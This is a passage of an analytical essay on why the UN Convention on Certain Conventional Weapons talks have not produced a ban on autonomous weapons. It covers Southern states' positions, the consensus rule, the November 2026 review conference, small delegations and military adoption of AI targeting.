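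They recommended basing the case on human dignity and asking for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control. Like Rosert in her later article, they wanted supporters to stay in the CCW and challenge consensus. They thought supporters needed about a third of all states, including influential ones, to move elsewhere, and the 30 countries then calling for a ban were too few and included no leading Western government.

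Southern states were already doing much of what Rosert and Sauer advise on substance. Ecuador had made the moral argument in 2014 and the African Group in 2018. Brazil and Chile had joined Austria in proposing a treaty on human control two years before the article appeared. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the campaign had also begun to adopt this idea. Their criticism therefore applies more to the campaign's early slogans than to the states Bode studied.

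Southern delegates also drew better arguments from the ban on blinding lasers. In November 2017, Egypt pointed out that states had begun work on that ban without first agreeing on a definition, and Algeria pointed out that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry. Neither argument depends on autonomous weapons causing a distinctive injury, as blinding lasers do.

A duty of human control, however, shifts the argument from what counts as an autonomous weapon to what counts as enough control. The United States told the same meeting that it preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that no fixed level suits every weapon. The NAM conceded in 2022 that concepts such as meaningful control "do not provide all answers".

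The advice on where to negotiate has held up less well. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that supporters should look for another forum because major military powers had repeatedly blocked progress. Well over a third of the UN's members now support a binding instrument, enough to meet the number Rosert and Sauer asked for, but not all of them have agreed to leave the CCW, and they do not include the leading military powers. Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge that, because they compared only two successful campaigns and one unfinished one, they could not say which elements mattered most or which combination would be enough.

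Bode names three signs that norm-making has succeeded: more states endorse meaningful human control, governments build it into their weapons programmes and security doctrines, and it becomes law. Statements can be evidence of the first sign, and joint statements show that governments coordinated their positions. To show that Southern states had influenced another government, a researcher would need to know why that government changed its position, for example from its internal papers or from interviews with its diplomats. A state that endorses human control may still oppose a ban. In November 2017 the United Kingdom said it had no intention of ever developing lethal systems that could operate without human control, but it opposed a ban in the same debate.

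## Why wide support has not produced a ban

In 2019 Bode left open whether the Southern states would succeed. She warned against expecting "overnight results", since many disarmament questions had taken decades to reach negotiations, although the nuclear ban had come surprisingly fast. Explanations for the lack of a ban therefore come from later events, other researchers and her other work.

Of Bode's three signs of success, wider endorsement of human control has partly appeared, its adoption in weapons programmes and doctrine is harder to find, and new law does not yet exist. In the report that the expert group adopted in September 2026, even the United States and Russia accepted that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of reporting by The Washington Post.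 The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets a looser standard, requiring "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but it had not appeared by late September.

Twelve years of talks is not long by Bode's standard. But states have to agree on a preventive ban before the weapons are in wide use, a deadline the nuclear ban did not have.

### The conference of November 2026

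The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what would follow. Løvold, a critic of the CCW process who works for Lex International, followed the text draft by draft. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), supports the outline of his account, describing how Russia repeatedly took the floor to object while negotiators considered a non-binding deal.

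Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the majority's proposal for a binding protocol in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol". Under another heavily qualified sentence, the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". A proposal on Friday afternoon for a "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

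Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages during the night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

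The resulting mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that states left undecided whether it will be legally binding. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. However, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so it gave way at least on the timetable.

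In the previous mandate, from 2023, states asked the expert group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research records. Somebody proposed the same verbs again that Thursday, but states did not adopt them. States have now gone from drafting elements to drafting the instrument itself, but they have hardly moved on its legal force.

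The Swiss foreign ministry, whose own ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Campaigners had wanted much more. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another NGO, spoke of an "empty agreement".

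Both readings are defensible. The mandate goes further than the previous one, but it is a defeat for the nearly 100 states that wanted to negotiate binding rules. For a ban, the defeat matters more, because the deleted phrase was the one that would have committed the drafters to prohibiting something.

### The consensus rule

The drafting record is strong evidence that the consensus rule kept negotiations from starting. A large majority of states wanted negotiations, but the text changed repeatedly to meet the objections of a few. Løvold names Russia and the United States as objectors, and The Straits Times includes Israel among the arms producers that oppose binding rules.

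The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in September, when US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the expert group's report on the last day. According to IANS, they removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that ethics be considered in their use, along with a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. Human Rights Watch still considered the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

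Every party has the same veto, but a veto can only block agreement. If Panama had blocked the November text, there would have been no mandate at all, which was acceptable to governments that wanted no treaty. This helps explain why the majority kept conceding. On the Friday, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the conference that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands".

A vote would probably have gone differently. The 70 parties that were ready in September to negotiate on the chair's text were a simple majority of the 128, though short of the two thirds that Rosert had proposed. The states that spoke up for binding rules in November would have reached two thirds if at least 86 of them were parties. But no voting rule could have made Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty. The consensus rule explains how a few governments could stop the rest, but not why they objected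 or why the others still negotiate in a forum where they can be stopped.

### Divisions among Southern states

Hoppenbrouwers looks for an explanation in the differences among Southern states. He sorts them by their power and their distance from likely wars, and finds that these two factors predict a government's policy better than its membership of the Global South. Small states tend to regard autonomous weapons as fundamentally dangerous and want a strict treaty soon. Brazil and Mexico, middle powers far from the main conflict zones, share many of the small states' criticisms.

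Turkey is closer to the fighting and does not support new law. It has said AI could benefit decision-making in conflict, and a Turkish company makes the Kargu, an autonomous attack drone. India, which already uses AI in drone swarms, says existing law is enough.

These differences weakened the NAM, whose 2017 statement had greatly increased the number of states asking for a treaty. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers in July 2024 that the movement "has not been very active" in the expert group because its members disagree. A diplomat quoted in another study (Bhila 2024, in *Strained missions*) called autonomous weapons "very far from our common interest" as NAM members. These are only two diplomats, but their remarks fit the public positions of India and Turkey.

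Hoppenbrouwers argues that the lack of a united front reduces the pressure on the expert group, though he calls this only "one factor". Judging by the events of November, it was a fairly small one. Russia held out against nearly 100 states, and it seems unlikely that it would have given way if India and Turkey had joined them. Accounts of that night don't list either country among the objectors, although most of the bargaining took place in private.

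If Russia and the United States dropped their objections, India or Turkey could still block a protocol. Hoppenbrouwers also expects some Southern governments to become more accepting of autonomous weapons as their rivals acquire them, so the majority for a treaty may not last.

### Small delegations and outside pressure

Ishmael Bhila, a researcher at Paderborn University, studied what the talks were like for the states with the fewest resources. Between May and December 2023 he interviewed ten diplomats from small states in the Global South: four from Africa, three from Asia, two from Latin America and one from the Middle East. He had also observed the expert group since 2022 and reviewed recordings going back to 2017.

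Each of the ten states had a single diplomat in Geneva for all disarmament questions. One diplomat, who had to read the whole report, recalled that a delegate from a weapons-producing country had asked which paragraph they were responsible for. The delegate had assumed that every state divided the text among several experts. Another diplomat said that their delegation did not have "the luxury" of eight experts, and that many capitals were 12 or 14 hours away by plane.

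Most of these governments had no national policy on the technology to guide their diplomats. Their priorities were debt, insurgency and development, which three interviewees called "bread and butter" issues. Within disarmament, some put nuclear weapons first.

Bhila also reports that small states sometimes keep quiet about autonomous weapons in exchange for support in trade and development forums. One diplomat he approached during a session was waiting to see what "our partners" thought, which Bhila took to mean China and Russia. Such pressure would matter if it were common, but its extent is unknown because Bhila promised his interviewees anonymity and does not connect any bargain to a particular vote or statement.

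His account of group statements bears directly on Bode's description of those from 2017 and 2018 as increasingly forceful and coordinated. According to one interviewee, whichever country chairs the NAM or the African Group drafts the joint statement by taking earlier text and "just changing a few things". The statements still record positions that members were willing to have read out in their name, but a series of similar statements may reflect the reuse of old text as much as the members' conviction.

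Some small states responded by forming their own group. Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began working together in 2020. Peru, El Salvador and Uruguay joined them, followed by Argentina, Ecuador, Palestine and Sierra Leone, and the ten submitted a joint working paper in 2021. By 2024 Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had also joined, bringing the group to fifteen members. Unlike the NAM's members, these governments already agreed with each other, and their diplomats could share the technical work. The group proposed the draft sixth protocol of 2023.

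Bhila believes that this draft pushed the major powers into writing their own proposals as draft articles. One diplomat told him that these were "the American way of extending their hand", but the diplomat was describing American motives from outside the American government. Interviewees can also misremember. One said that Brazil, Chile and Mexico were at first "veering towards" voluntary guidelines, but Brazil and Chile had joined Austria in proposing a binding instrument in 2018.

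A small delegation can still argue well in the group. One diplomat told Bhila that the United States took Palestine's arguments seriously, although Palestine's delegation consisted of a single woman. But smaller delegations could not keep up with the line-by-line edits in the long final session in September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's report. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

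Limited capacity therefore helps explain why the September report lost so many safeguards, since a delegation cannot defend a sentence if it has not noticed the deletion. It explains much less about November, when everyone could see the disputed words on a screen. The Russian delegation had no instructions to negotiate, and more lawyers from Panama would not have changed that.

### Weapons already in use

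Bode had developed another explanation before she wrote about the Global South. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), she and Hendrik Huelss argued that norms also emerge outside formal debate, when states develop and use weapons. They criticised constructivists for concentrating on deliberation and on fundamental norms, such as the broad principles in treaties. They focused on "procedural norms", standards of what is appropriate that grow out of the way people do things. For example, if operators routinely approved a machine's targets after a few seconds, that might come to count as enough human control, even though no government had defended that standard in Geneva.

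Bode, Huelss and three colleagues applied this argument to China, Russia and the United States in their 2023 article on the prospects for global governance. They compared how the three countries pursue these technologies with how they act in the CCW talks, and concluded that the countries' differing approaches make agreement difficult in a forum that works by consensus. They thought regulation was still possible, but that it depended on a state or group of states being ready to lead a process outside the CCW.

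Armed forces are adopting autonomous weapons and AI while the talks continue. Bhila writes that the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon is believed to have been in Libya in 2020, and Reuters reports that forces have since used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. According to the Post, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

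A chatbot that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon if people decide on each attack. But human review of targets identified by AI was one of the safeguards that the United States and Russia had removed from the September report. The coincidence is what Bode and Huelss would lead one to expect, but it does not prove that military practice caused the deletion.

Bode's 2019 article fits awkwardly with the argument she made with Huelss. She took her definition of a norm from their work, but looked for norm-making in speeches, working papers and attendance figures, the kind of formal deliberation they had accused other scholars of favouring. The two articles are compatible if states make norms in several places and the Geneva talks are one of them. The 2019 article leaves room for this by counting adoption in weapons practice and doctrine as a sign of success.

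Whether researchers study UN debates or the use of weapons still affects which states they count as norm-makers. A small state can speak at the UN, but it cannot set a precedent by using weapons it does not have. India and Turkey can, so by the reasoning of the 2018 article they may also be Southern norm-makers, working against the norm that supporters of a ban want. Bode's 2019 article does not consider them in that role because she studied the South mainly through its demands for new law.

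Military use cannot be the whole explanation, because many armies had used landmines for decades before states agreed to ban them in 1997. The argument is also hard to test, because armed forces rarely disclose how much time or information an operator has before approving a strike.

### Which explanations compete

A government that is investing in autonomous weapons has a reason to object to a treaty, and the consensus rule lets it veto one. Small delegations make it easier to veto individual sentences of a draft. This can happen even if the Global South is united, although division probably makes objecting less embarrassing.

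The explanations imply different outcomes if supporters of a treaty left the CCW, as Løvold now urges. If the need for consensus is the main obstacle, supporters should be able to adopt a ban elsewhere, as others did for landmines and nuclear weapons, which is why Hoppenbrouwers sees promise in the General Assembly. But if the leading military powers set the norm through their practice, a treaty without them might change little on the battlefield. And if Hoppenbrouwers is right about geopolitics, some Southern states that now support a treaty would hesitate to join one that did not bind their rivals.

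The evidence from 2026 cannot settle this, because all of it comes from a forum that requires consensus. It does show what stopped negotiations there, since Løvold's account links particular objections to particular changes in the text. It is still unknown how many states would sign a treaty negotiated elsewhere, and how many of those states have autonomous weapons to give up.
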